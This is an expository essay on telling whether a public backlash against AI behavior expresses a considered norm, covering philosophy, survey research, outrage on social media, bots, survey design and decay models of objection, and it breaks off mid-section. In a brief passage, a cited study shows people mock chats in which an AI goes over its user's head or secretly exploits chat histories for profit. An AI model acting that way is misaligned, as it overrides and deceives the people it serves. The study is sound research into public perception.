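# Criteria for judging whether a public backlash against AI behavior expresses a considered norm

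## What it means for a backlash to express a considered norm

A backlash against an AI system is a burst of public objection to something the system does, or to a change in what it does. Users post complaints, journalists report them, and within days the developer has to decide whether to alter the system, restore what it removed, or leave things as they are. Some developers decide quickly. OpenAI, for example, reversed itself twice in 2025 over GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The complaints may express a standard that people would stand by and think any such system ought to meet, which is a reason to change the system. They may instead express annoyance at something unfamiliar, which people will forget within a month whatever the developer does. The decision is hard because, in the first week, both kinds of complaint come with equally angry posts and equally large headlines.

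A developer can err by giving in to every burst of annoyance, which lets whoever complained last shape the system, or by waiting out every complaint, which will eventually include one that deserved an answer. Philosophers and survey researchers worked on much the same problem for decades before chatbots existed, mostly by asking when an expressed opinion should count as someone's real view. Their work is the main source of the four markers examined below. A marker is an observable feature of a backlash that counts as evidence for or against a considered norm behind it.

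### Preferences, moral beliefs and norms

Suppose an AI assistant starts bringing up, unprompted, things its users told it months earlier. One user dislikes this and switches it off, but doesn't mind if a neighbor likes it. She has a momentary preference, a like or dislike felt at the time that a person may later drop or would not ask others to follow. Another user has a personal moral belief: he thinks it is wrong for a machine to keep what people confide in it without asking them first, and he would think so even if nobody agreed with him. A social norm requires more than one person, and those people must have beliefs about each other.

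*The Grammar of Society* (2006), by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, defines social norms using two kinds of belief. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. A social norm exists in a group when enough of its members know of a rule and prefer to follow it on condition that they believe both that most of the others follow it and that most of the others think they should. Someone who waits his turn at a counter because everybody does, and because pushing ahead would earn him dirty looks, is following a social norm. If he would still wait when everyone else pushed ahead and saw nothing wrong with it, he is acting on a moral belief of his own.

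Applying this to AI takes care because the rule binds the system and its developer rather than the people who object, and the behavior is usually so new that nobody has settled expectations about it. A backlash in its first week therefore rarely expresses a social norm about the new behavior in Bicchieri's full sense. More often, people extend to the machine a norm they already keep among themselves, such as not repeating confidences, or they voice moral beliefs without knowing how many others share them. The backlash then changes what they believe about others' views. Someone who sees ten thousand objections concludes that most people disapprove, which may be true, but the objections may also come from a small, active minority. Asking "Do you object?" is therefore too coarse for a survey. Surveys need separate questions about what respondents think is right and what they believe most others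 think is right, because the second answer can change within days while the first stays the same.

A considered norm is a standard that people believe applies to everyone in similar cases and would still hold after learning the facts, hearing objections and seeing the drawbacks. This definition is looser than Bicchieri's in that people need not yet expect one another to uphold the standard, but stricter in that they would have to keep holding it after reflection. Many social norms exist without anyone having thought about them, and Bicchieri describes norms that most of the people who follow them privately dislike, while each supposes that the others approve.

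### Rawls's considered judgments

The standard philosophical sense of "considered" comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defined considered judgments as those people make in conditions favorable to their sense of justice, where the common excuses for getting things wrong do not apply. He excluded judgments people make with hesitation or little confidence, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. His earlier article, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), lists more conditions. The judge must first inquire carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have a fair opportunity to state their side. The judgment must also be stable, by which Rawls meant that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way.

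By Rawls's conditions, the first week of a backlash is about the worst time to look for considered judgments. Many of the people objecting are upset, few know exactly what the system did, and they have heard the developer's side only through a press statement, if at all. But Rawls sorted judgments by the circumstances in which people make them, so a judgment that fails his conditions may still be right, and the person who made it may still hold it once calm.

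Rawls's 1951 list also requires that people reach the judgments without consciously applying a moral principle. He meant to use the judgments to test principles, and a judgment derived from a principle cannot test it. By 1971 he was describing a process in which a person revises her principles to fit her judgments, and her judgments to fit her principles, until the two agree. He called the result reflective equilibrium. So for Rawls, even a considered judgment is a starting point that may later be revised.

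### What survey answers measure

Political scientists approached the problem through response instability: people often answer the same question differently when an interviewer asks it again. In 1964, Philip Converse reported on interviews with the same Americans over four years. Only about thirteen in twenty took the same side of a typical policy question in two successive interviews, when ten in twenty would have done so by chance. He argued that only a minority has real and stable opinions on any given issue, while the rest have none and pick an answer more or less at random to be polite. He later called these answers "non-attitudes". For one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, a model with just these two groups fitted the data almost perfectly.

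Converse found that people who had raised an issue of their own accord elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on that issue. People who write to a developer unprompted resemble this group, so his data suggest that a backlash is not mostly noise. His warning about noise applies better to an opinion poll that the developer commissions a week later, in which a thousand people give views on the assistant's memory, a subject they had never thought about.

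Other researchers, most prominently Christopher Achen, argued that people have stable attitudes and only appear to waver because survey questions are vague and the answer choices are hard to match to what they think. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, described the dispute as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions", and thought that both sides had missed something. When given the chance to talk, nearly all their respondents had something relevant to say, often on both sides of the issue.

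*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman 1992), the mature version of their account, came five years later and began from two problems with survey answers. First, many people's answers changed over time. In a 1980 panel, only 45 to 55 percent of people gave the same answer in June as in January to questions about relations with Russia and the level of government services, and about 30 percent could have done so by chance. Second, trivial features of a questionnaire changed answers substantially. In a Cold War experiment, 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but this rose to 73 percent when the interviewer first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favored.

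Their theory has three axioms about "considerations", meaning any reasons for favoring one side of an issue over the other.

- Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- They answer a question by averaging over the considerations that happen to be salient at that moment.
- Chance decides which considerations come to mind, with an advantage for whatever the person has thought about recently.

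Zaller and Feldman tested their first axiom with a 1987 telephone survey that reached 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. Half the respondents said what a question brought to mind before answering it, and roughly three quarters of them showed some conflict over the issue across the two interviews. The other half explained an answer they had just given, and between 36 and 48 percent of them showed conflict. One respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Neither answer was insincere or random. People's remarks also correlated with their answers, at about 0.4 when the remarks came first and 0.7 when they came afterwards, though Zaller and Feldman concede that a correlation alone does not show that the thoughts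 produced the answers.

This is probably the most useful theory for the first week of a backlash. A week of stories about an assistant that repeats confidences makes one consideration come easily to everyone's mind, and a survey taken that week will pick it up. A respondent who objects is truthfully reporting what is on her mind. But her answer doesn't show what she will think in three months, when the reasons on the other side (it saves her repeating herself, for example) come to mind as easily.

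The theory can also mislead if one applies it to every opinion. Kinder (2006) argued in *Belief systems today* that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much study as non-attitudes, and Zaller later revised his model to include attitudes that political elites find harder to shape. Some objections to AI behavior will be firmly held from the first day, but they are difficult to identify.

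### Tests for opinions worth acting on

The pollster Daniel Yankelovich, founder of the research organization Public Agenda, proposed a way to distinguish considered opinion from unconsidered opinion. In *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice* (2004), a talk looking back on his book *Coming to Public Judgment*, he described "raw opinion" as the view of people who have given a subject ten minutes. Such opinion is unstable and grossly contradictory, and the people who hold it are not fully aware of its consequences. They reach "public judgment" once they have corrected these faults, so an opinion can be tested for stability, consistency and acceptance of consequences. His main complaint about polling was that ordinary polls apply none of these tests. A poll showing 70 percent support can therefore reflect either firm conviction or support that disappears when people learn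 the price, as support for a health-care plan once did.

Yankelovich thought that people greatly exaggerate the role of information in moving from opinion to judgment. The move also takes emotional work, so a blog post explaining how the assistant's memory works will not be enough. He also observed that the time required varies enormously, from weeks on some issues to centuries on slavery and the rights of women. A company that waits a month to see whether an objection matures may well be judging it partway through the process.

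Tests of whether a backlash expresses a considered norm depend partly on views about how decisions should be made. Price and Neijens (1997), in *Opinion Quality in Public-Opinion Research*, asked what criteria of quality could apply to public opinion. Researchers were then building new instruments, such as deliberative polls, to record views that were better informed or more thought through. Price and Neijens argued that any conception of good opinion is tied to a conception of good democratic decision making, and that the existing conceptions of opinion quality contain contradictions and ambiguities. Similarly, someone who thinks that an AI developer should answer chiefly to its users will look for different qualities in an objection than someone who thinks that the developer should protect third parties.

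*Argument repertoire* describes a score devised by Cappella, Price and Nir that gives people a point for each relevant reason they can offer for or against their own view. The score is a sensible way to find out whether somebody has thought about an issue, but high scorers also tend to be older, better educated, more interested in politics and more attached to their parties. A developer who weighted objections by this score would, perhaps without noticing, give more weight to people who are practiced at argument, even though someone who can say only "it shouldn't do that" may hold the standard just as firmly.

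The harshest review of the older tests, *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness* (Druckman, 2013), found that political communication shapes all the criteria researchers most often use, including being informed, holding attitudes that fit together and connecting opinions to values. Druckman's best evidence is a month-long experiment on universal health care that he ran with colleagues. At the start, they randomly gave each participant one strong argument for it or one strong argument against it. People who then read nothing relevant until they saw the opposite argument in the last week forgot the first and followed the second. People who saw the first argument repeated in between, or who chose their own reading and chose more of the same, rejected the opposing argument. Their final opinions were stable, but would have been just as stable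 in the opposite direction if they had been randomly given the other argument first.

That result is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognize a considered norm by how firmly people hold it. A backlash creates these same conditions: a strong first message, heavy repetition, and readers free to choose more of what they already agree with. On consistency, Druckman also cites a long-standing finding that many Americans endorse civil liberties in the abstract but reject them in concrete cases. No single test separates thought from habit, which is the main reason to use several that fail in different ways.

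### The four markers and their ancestry

Persistence is the share of people who still object once news coverage has subsided, and it is best measured by following the same people over time. The measure comes directly from Converse's repeated interviews and Yankelovich's test of stability. The follow-up has to wait until coverage subsides because, according to Zaller and Feldman's theory, the same consideration keeps coming to mind first until then.

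Reflective endorsement means that people keep their objection after they have learned the facts and the downsides, heard the opposing arguments, and had time to think. Earlier versions of this idea include Yankelovich's test of consequences and Rawls's demand for an inquiry and a hearing. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* quotes a defense of deliberative polling that proposes a "deliberative discount", under which top-of-the-head views count as real views but get less weight until they have survived a serious discussion.

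The third marker is agreement across groups with differing stakes. A stakes group consists of people who stand to gain or lose in the same way from the behavior or its removal, and the marker is present when a majority within each of several opposed groups objects. This draws on Rawls, who excluded judgments from which the judge stands to gain. A developer cannot remove its users' interests, but if people who benefit from the assistant's long memory object to it along with people who suffer from it, self-interest is a poor explanation for their shared objection. The survey tradition offers less on this point, although Yankelovich borrowed from Hannah Arendt the idea that judgment comes from looking at an issue from many people's positions.

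The last marker is consistency with prior principles, meaning general standards that people stated before the incident. Converse studied a similar property he called "constraint", the degree to which one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. Yankelovich distrusted people who deduce their positions from an ideology, and his test rules out only gross contradiction. Under Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a conflict between an objection and an earlier principle may be a reason to revise the principle.

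### Evidence of a norm, or part of what makes one

There are two ways to understand the markers. On the evidence reading, a considered norm already exists when the backlash begins, at least as a settled disposition, meaning that people would still support the standard if someone explained the facts and its drawbacks to them. The markers are evidence of that disposition, but they can appear without it, as in Druckman's experiment, or be absent when people have it, for example because they have stopped complaining after giving up hope of an answer.

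On the constitutive reading, a backlash may not express any definite norm in its first week. People start with a mixture of considerations and form a norm by arguing, learning the drawbacks of the alternatives and finding that they still object. Going through that process is what makes the norm considered. The passage that Involve quotes is closer to this reading, since it treats the conclusions of a well-run deliberative poll as the public's considered judgments whether or not anyone changed their mind. Zaller and Feldman's account of ambivalent respondents also fits this reading better, while Converse's minority with stable opinions fits the evidence reading better.

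Whether these markers are evidence of a considered norm or part of what makes a norm considered affects how a developer can respond to a backlash. If they are evidence, the developer can act early when some of them are clearly present, and a missing marker only lowers its confidence. If they are constitutive, a developer that acts in the first week cannot be responding to a considered norm about the new behavior, because people have not formed one yet. Its task is then to give people the means and time to form one. Its conduct also affects which norm they form, for example if it withholds facts or asks for reactions only in terms that suit it.

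Each reading fits some of the four markers better than others. Reflective endorsement is close to the meaning of "considered", so it is natural to read it as constitutive, although the words "would still hold" in the definition allow for people who have not yet had occasion to reflect. Persistence is harder to treat as constitutive, because people forget about things they would object to again if reminded. Agreement across groups is surely only evidence, because a group that alone bears a harm can hold a considered norm against it even if everyone else is indifferent.

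On either reading, a considered norm may still be mistaken. People can reflect carefully from a false premise nobody knew to question, and a prejudice can last for generations and be consistent with everything else its holders profess. Rawls left even considered judgments open to revision for such reasons. A developer that finds a considered norm behind a backlash has a strong reason to take the objection seriously, because it reflects what people would stand by. The decision to comply also depends on whether the norm is sound and whom compliance would harm.

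## How to measure an objection that is loudest on social media

Before a developer can apply any of the four markers, it has to find out who objects, what they object to, and how firmly. It usually starts with the posts, petitions, thumbs-down ratings, cancellations and press coverage it already has. These all originate with people who chose to act, and they don't show how many others could have acted but didn't.

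### What the usual signals leave out

Social media posts are the quickest way to learn what people object to, because people state the complaint in their own words, but they are a poor measure of how many people object. One user can write forty posts in a week, while someone who is not on the platform writes none, even if her friends often tell the assistant her secrets.

Petitions come closer to counting people, but they record only one side. How often a petition is shared is also a poor estimate of its support. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of 24,785 Change.org petitions and more than 1.2 million posts on X that linked to them. The study found that moral outrage helped petitions spread but did not always bring them signatures.

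A thumbs-down rating applies to a single answer and usually comes without a reason. A user who thinks the assistant should not remember his divorce presses the same button as a user who got a wrong train time. Ratings also leave out people who have stopped using the assistant or never started.

Cancellations seem more trustworthy than social media posts because the user gives up the service. But people also cancel over the price or because a rival has released something better, and people who depend on the assistant for work may object strongly and stay. People can also make a sacrifice without thinking it through. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on the wish to punish AI, describes an experiment in which a computer program gave participants less than a fair share of some money. The participants gave up part of their own reward to reduce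 the program's share, and later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

Press coverage shows a developer what journalists found newsworthy. Many journalists find their stories by reading social media posts, so counting both the articles and the posts may largely count the same evidence twice.

### Why online outrage looks bigger than it is

Social media also changes how people phrase an objection. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked United Airlines plane. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage, defined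 as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then checked whether the likes and shares a user's outraged tweets received one day predicted how much outrage the user expressed the next.

In one study, when the likes and shares on Twitter users' outraged tweets doubled, the users expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage on their next day of tweeting, after adjusting for how much they tweeted and for the feedback on their other tweets. The researchers expect the effect to add up over time and to be larger for accounts with big followings. Users in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage whatever their own ideology, and feedback affected them less, perhaps because they could already see from their feeds what was normal there.

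Correlations like these cannot establish causation, so the team also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants first scrolled through twelve tweets from a fictional network. Half saw a feed in which nine tweets expressed outrage, and the rest saw a feed with none. They then chose thirty times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to "post", with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. On the first choice, participants who had seen the outraged feed favored the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one. Those who had seen the neutral feed started out favoring neutral tweets, but in the first experiment, where outrage earned more likes, they moved toward outrage over the trials. The experiments show that people quickly learn which tone gets likes, but because participants were picking ready-made tweets to earn likes, their choices don't show whether their opinions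 changed. The same could happen in a backlash. A user who got three likes for a mild complaint and three hundred for a furious one has a reason to make the next one furious, even if he thinks no worse of the assistant.

Readers also tend to overestimate the outrage behind a post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, used the classifier to find people tweeting about American politics, and messaged them within fifteen minutes to ask how outraged they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had been. The first study had 133 writers and 110 observers, the second had 200 and 190, and the third showed the second study's tweets to 350 new observers. In each study, the observers' ratings were about 0.6 points higher than the writers' own on a seven-point scale. Observers did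 not overestimate happiness. Those who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage more, although the correlation was weak (about 0.2). If the same holds for product complaints, staff who monitor social media all day may be poor judges of how angry the public is.

The researchers then showed 600 people one of two feeds whose authors had reported equal outrage. Observers had strongly overestimated the outrage in the first feed's tweets and read the second feed's more accurately. People who saw the first feed rated the network's collective outrage at 5.82, against 3.53 for the second. Much of that gap follows from how the researchers picked the tweets. But 5.82 is also higher than 5.30, the average rating for the same tweets when observers read them one at a time, which suggests that people give extra weight to the angriest messages when they judge a crowd.

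This research covered only political tweets by people willing to answer a stranger's message. The researchers also could not fully distinguish between readers misreading the tweets and writers sounding angrier than they felt. Either way, a developer that judges the strength of an objection by the tone of the posts will probably overestimate it.

Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analyzed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions over three years and found that people who gave their names were more aggressive than people who did not. They explain such aggression as an attempt to enforce a social norm, which people are happy to do under their own names. Anger alone is therefore no reason to dismiss an objection as trolling, but it is a poor measure of how widely people share the objection.

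### People who say nothing

In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the spiral of silence. According to the theory, people watch which opinions are gaining ground, and those who think they are in the minority say less because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the other side look bigger, which silences more of them, though a small core keeps talking. Researchers still dispute how much of this silence comes from fear of isolation.

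Such a spiral could start when people overestimate outrage. Brady and colleagues suggest that moderate people may hold back because they mistake the outrage they see for the majority's feeling. Suppose that most users like an assistant's long memory, but the first to say so gets two hundred sarcastic replies. If the rest then keep quiet, outsiders will see what looks like near-unanimous objection. The reverse can happen in a forum of enthusiasts, where a member who finds the memory creepy may decide that objecting isn't worth the argument. A developer therefore can't treat silence as consent or as agreement with whoever is loudest, and has to ask people in private.

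### Accounts with nobody behind them

Some of the accounts posting an objection may be automated. In March 2026 the singer Chappell Roan faced a backlash over a security guard's treatment of a child, and the research firm GUDEA examined 100,030 posts about it by 54,334 users over three days. According to IBTimes UK's *Is Chappell Roan Victim To 'Bot-Driven Online Attack'?*, the firm classed 4.2 percent of the users as "non-typical", meaning probably automated, and these users produced more than 23 percent of the posts. Each suspect account posted roughly ten times on average, compared with one and a half times for the others. Counting accounts instead of posts would have removed most of this distortion, but the backlash would still have been visible because about 52,000 other accounts had also posted.

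The opposite danger is dismissing a real objection as foreign propaganda, which would have been wrong about nearly all of the opposition to AI data centers. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a network of about 200,000 automated accounts that it suspected Chinese operators were running, and that some had posted claims that AI data centers raise household electricity bills and strain the grid. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* gives the number of accounts posting about data centers as 200, or one in a thousand. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Clemson University researcher found that most of those accounts had no engagement at all. Many residents had their own reasons to object, and Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm* cites a poll in which local environmental and economic harms were the biggest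 driver of the protests.

Developers cannot rely on software to remove fake accounts. In Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), a researcher on social bots recalls that in 2023 his team found more than a thousand AI-run accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams only because the operators had carelessly left in some of ChatGPT's refusal messages. The team's detection tool could not tell the accounts from people, and language models have improved a good deal since.

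### What people count as bad behavior

A developer needs to know what people object to as well as how many object, and their answers depend heavily on how they are asked. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 non-experts about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, moving from general questions to specific ones. Only about a third of the participants mentioned anything bad when asked what these systems are and how people use them. Half did when asked what they thought of the systems in general, and all but two did when asked how AI can be bad.

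Banks then showed all 28 participants seven mock conversations, each built around a different moral violation. Twenty-five condemned an AI that told someone to write a paper illogically, and 20 condemned one that went over its user's head to a superior officer. But only six condemned an AI that revealed it had been using a person's entire chat history to improve itself and make more money. Six called that good, most of the rest had mixed feelings, and some said the user should have known. In most of the scenarios, people also complained that the AI was rude or pushy, or that it hadn't done what the user asked.

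Several themes prominent in public debate hardly came up in Banks's interviews, including the use of environmental resources and taking work from writers and artists. This is another reason not to infer public concern from headlines. Banks's participants were a small convenience sample with few conservatives, and one person did all the coding, so the proportions are weak evidence about the public at large. The interviews are more useful for writing survey questions. They suggest that a survey should separate "it did the job badly" from "it was wrong to do that", and should ask who is at fault, because many participants blamed the programmers or the users.

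### A survey for the week of a backlash

The first step is to choose respondents at random. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, so the results can represent people who would never have volunteered an opinion. A developer can draw users at random from its account records, but to reach non-users it needs a polling firm that recruits at random, for example from a list of addresses. Non-users belong in the survey because a considered norm is supposed to apply to everyone, and because an assistant can affect people who never open it. A pop-up poll in the app or a link on social media is unsuitable because angry people and bots will answer it first. Even a random sample will be skewed if angry people are more likely to reply, so the developer should compare respondents with non-respondents on whatever it knows about both, such as how often they use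 the assistant.

Respondents next answer an open question about whether anything an AI system did lately has bothered them, then say whether they have heard of the incident. Both questions have to come before any description of the incident, because the description would make respondents aware of it. Some people claim to have heard of any incident they are asked about, so it helps to include one that never happened and count how many say they have heard of it.

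The interviewer then describes the behavior neutrally. For the assistant's memory, the description might read, "The assistant keeps a record of what people tell it and may bring it up in later conversations without being asked. Users can switch this off." Words like "spying" or "personalized" would suggest which answer is expected. The developer can check the wording by having one critic and one defender of the feature approve it before it goes out. The description should also be concrete. Banks cites research showing that people judge distant, abstract violations more harshly than close ones, because they apply principles and ignore the circumstances. More people would therefore probably object if asked about "AI storing personal data" than if asked about this feature. Zaller and Feldman's respondents changed their answers considerably with the order of questions, so the developer should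 also give random halves of the sample different wordings and see whether the result holds.

Questions about the objection itself should distinguish preferences from norms. One can ask whether the respondent would want the feature for herself, whether it is wrong for any assistant to do this without asking first, and what she believes most other people think. If she doesn't want the feature and believes most people hate it, but sees nothing wrong with an assistant doing this unasked, she has read the coverage but doesn't share the objection.

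### How firm the objection is

Daniel Yankelovich, whose tests of public judgment the previous section described, also devised a short measure of firmness in the early 1980s. He called it the Mushiness Index. MediaPost's *Mushiness*, a column by a former head of his firm, traces it to a two-year research project that *Time* magazine paid for. *Time* was going to mark mushy results in its own polls but never did, and Yankelovich later concluded that the idea did not suit journalists, who wanted facts. Faunalytics' *Overcoming The Illusion Of Public Opinion* sets out the four questions:

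- How much does the issue affect you personally?
- Do you feel you have enough information about it?
- How often do you discuss it with family and friends?
- How firm is your position?

People who score low on these questions have mushy opinions, which are likely to be unstable and contradictory. High scores predict stable opinions but not well-informed ones, because the second question asks how informed people feel. According to MediaPost, people who feel knowledgeable hold firmer opinions whether or not what they know is correct, and giving them opposing facts is futile. The column adds that social media discussion now seems to make opinions both firmer and more extreme, which is not what Yankelovich had hoped.

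The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure moral conviction, the degree to which people see their position on an issue as a matter of right and wrong. *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts*, a Dutch study of attitudes to the blackface character Zwarte Piet, used a four-question version of this measure. One question asks how far a person's position is "a reflection of your core moral beliefs and convictions". The four answers were consistent enough to combine into one score, with a reliability of 0.85 before the experiment and 0.91 after. In Skitka's research, people with strong moral conviction about an issue were more likely to act on it politically, and kept more distance from those who disagreed, than people who held equally strong attitudes without that conviction.

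People can score high on how firmly they hold an objection or on how strongly they see it as a moral matter without scoring high on both. One user may be certain that he hates the assistant's new voice, and unlikely to change his mind, but see nothing moral in it. Another may call the memory feature wrong even though she first thought about it a minute ago. A developer trying to identify a considered norm is looking for people who score high on both measures.

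Both scores probably run high during a backlash, because people who have spent the week reading and arguing about the assistant will feel informed and will truthfully report discussing it often. Moral conviction can grow too, and the Zwarte Piet study measured it before and after participants encountered a group's statements to see whether it rose. In the first week, it is therefore safer to rely on how firm people say their position is than on how much they have talked about it.

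### A worked example

In this invented example, the assistant has 20 million users in one country. In the week after it starts bringing up old conversations, 12,000 posts object and 500 defend it. Objections make up 96 percent of the posts, but they come from 4,000 accounts. The developer commissions a survey of 1,000 people, half of them users, and asks whether it is wrong for any assistant to bring up old conversations without asking first. The developer counts an objection as firm if the person says they are unlikely to change their mind and also scores high on moral conviction.

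| Group | Interviewed | Object | Object firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who had heard of the incident | 150 | 75 | 40 |
| Users who had not | 350 | 70 | 18 |
| Non-users who had heard of it | 50 | 30 | 12 |
| Non-users who had not | 450 | 180 | 30 |

Among users, 145 of 500 (29 percent) object, with a margin of error of about four points, so the 96 percent figure was far too high. Non-users object more often (42 percent), but only a fifth of those objectors hold their view firmly, compared with two fifths of the users who object. The developer should not simply combine the two groups' results, because users made up half of the sample and may be a much smaller part of the population.

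Among users, 50 percent of those who had heard of the incident object, compared with 20 percent of those who hadn't. The coverage may have persuaded them, or people who already cared about privacy may have been the ones following the story. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but the 20 percent is useful either way, because those users objected after only a neutral description. The 60 percent among non-users who had heard of it is much less useful, because it comes from 50 people and has a margin of error of about 14 points.

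The developer still has reason to take the backlash seriously, because 58 of the 500 users object firmly. That is 11.6 percent, or about 2.3 million of the 20 million users, and even the low end of the margin of error is well over a million. The share of users who object is much smaller than it appeared from the posts, but there are several hundred firm objectors for every account that posted, and nearly all of them had said nothing.

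## Persistence after the news cycle

In the invented survey above, 58 of 500 users objected firmly to an assistant that brings up old conversations. They said so in the week of the coverage, when people can easily tell an interviewer that they won't change their minds. The developer can check whether their objections last by asking them again once the coverage is over.

The second answer is informative because people can give the same answer for different reasons during the coverage. One woman objects because the assistant breaks a standard she holds. Her neighbor objects only because the week's articles are on his mind, as in Zaller and Feldman's theory, and he may well answer differently once they stop. The woman thinks of her standard when asked, even without the articles. An objection is therefore more likely to last if people hold a standard than if they are reacting to the news.

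The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how public attention to an issue fades. "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), his essay on public concern for the environment, describes an issue-attention cycle with five stages. In the first, a problem exists and may worry experts, but the public pays little attention. In the second, a dramatic event alarms people, and they are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. In the third, they realize what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangement that causes the problem. Interest declines in the fourth, and in the fifth the issue gets little attention for a long period, with occasional revivals.

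Downs thought people lose interest because they get discouraged, feel threatened by the subject, or become bored. None of these reasons means they have decided the problem was harmless. He also thought the cycle was typical of problems that hurt a minority while the arrangement that causes them benefits a majority, which could describe many features of an AI system. The end of the coverage therefore doesn't show that people have stopped objecting, though it is a good time to ask them what they think.

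### Attention, the share who object, and the same people objecting

Attention can persist, and a developer can easily track it by counting articles, posts and searches. The share of people who object can also persist, and measuring it takes repeated surveys, each with a new random sample. Finally, the same individuals can keep objecting. To find out whether they do, the developer needs a panel, a group of people it interviews more than once.

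A backlash can persist in online posts, in the share of people who object, or in the views of the same individuals, and one kind of persistence does not guarantee the others. A few hundred committed people can keep a hashtag going while most users have no opinion, so the eight months of #keep4o posts by users who wanted GPT-4o back are not enough to show how many others agreed. An objection can also disappear from social media while half the public would still voice it if asked. The share who object can stay at 40 percent even though the people objecting change each time, as would happen if most of them were answering more or less at random. Only a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can detect this turnover.

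The follow-up should wait until the weekly number of articles returns to about its level before the incident, and it should use exactly the same question. If the developer has changed the feature in the meantime, users have nothing left to complain about, so asking whether they are satisfied will make the objection seem to have faded. It is better to ask whether bringing back the old behavior would be wrong.

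### A decay curve with a floor

The simplest useful model of the share who object assumes that part of the first week's objection fades at a steady rate and part of it doesn't fade:

s(t) = b + (s0 − b)e^(−λt)

Here s(t) is the share who object t weeks after the first survey, s0 is the share in that survey, and b is the share that remains after the rest has faded. The constant e is about 2.718, and λ (lambda) sets how fast objection fades. The share above b starts at s0 − b and halves every (ln 2)/λ weeks.

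Suppose that 60 percent object at the start, 42 percent after four weeks and 36 percent after eight. The surveys are equally spaced, so the part above the floor must shrink by the same factor each time:

(42 − b)/(60 − b) = (36 − b)/(42 − b)

Multiplying out gives 12b = 396, so b is 33 percent. The part above the floor is then 27, 9 and 3 points, falling to a third every four weeks. That makes λ equal to (ln 3)/4, or about 0.27 per week, and the half-life about 2.5 weeks. According to the model, more than half of the initial objection will remain, though a developer that noticed only the drop from 60 to 36 percent might expect it to disappear by the end of the year. The evidence for a floor is that the share fell by 18 points in the first four weeks and by only 6 in the next four.

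Three surveys are just enough to calculate the model's three unknowns, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. The estimated floor is also sensitive to sampling error. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. If the week-four figure were 44 percent instead of 42, the floor would be 28 percent, and if it were 40 percent, the floor would be 35. A fourth survey would test the model, which predicts about 33 percent in week 16. A result of 25 percent would mean that the objection was still fading. The curve also assumes that nothing new happens, so a second incident or a concession by the developer would mean starting the estimate again.

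Even a well-measured floor includes people who agree with almost anything an interviewer puts to them, so it is not the share of people who hold a considered norm. The developer can estimate the number of such people by asking about a harmless feature that nobody has complained about. If 8 percent call that feature wrong too, about 8 points of the floor may be weak evidence of a considered norm.

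### Turnover in a panel

Now suppose the developer interviews the same 1,000 people in week 1 and week 8. Of these, 400 object in week 1 and 360 in week 8.

| | Object in week 8 | Don't object in week 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in week 1 | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Don't object in week 1 | 110 | 490 | 600 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

The panel shows that 260 people changed their position, with 150 dropping the objection and 110 adopting it. Two surveys of different people would have shown only a four-point fall, about what sampling error alone can produce.

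Of the 400 people who objected in week 1, 250 objected again in week 8. If people's answers in week 8 were unrelated to their answers in week 1, 36 percent of the original objectors, or 144 people, would have objected again. The maximum possible was 360, the total number who objected in week 8. The 250 is well above chance, so many of these people must have some lasting reason to object. But only 63 percent of the original objectors still object, so a developer that assumed the same 40 percent of people had been unhappy all along would be wrong about 150 of them.

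A panel's first interview makes people think about a subject they might otherwise have ignored, and those who care most may be the most willing to do a second one. Interviewing a fresh random sample in week 8 alongside the panel helps detect both sources of bias. The developer should also keep interviewing people who stop using the assistant. If the angriest users leave and drop out of the panel, their absence will make the objection seem to fade.

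### Answers that change when nothing has happened

Some of the 260 who changed sides probably gave a different answer without having changed their minds. Converse found this kind of instability in answers about policy, and it occurs in answers to moral questions too. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to ten times in two weeks which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. They changed the order of the patients and their details so that people would be less likely to recognize a repeated case.

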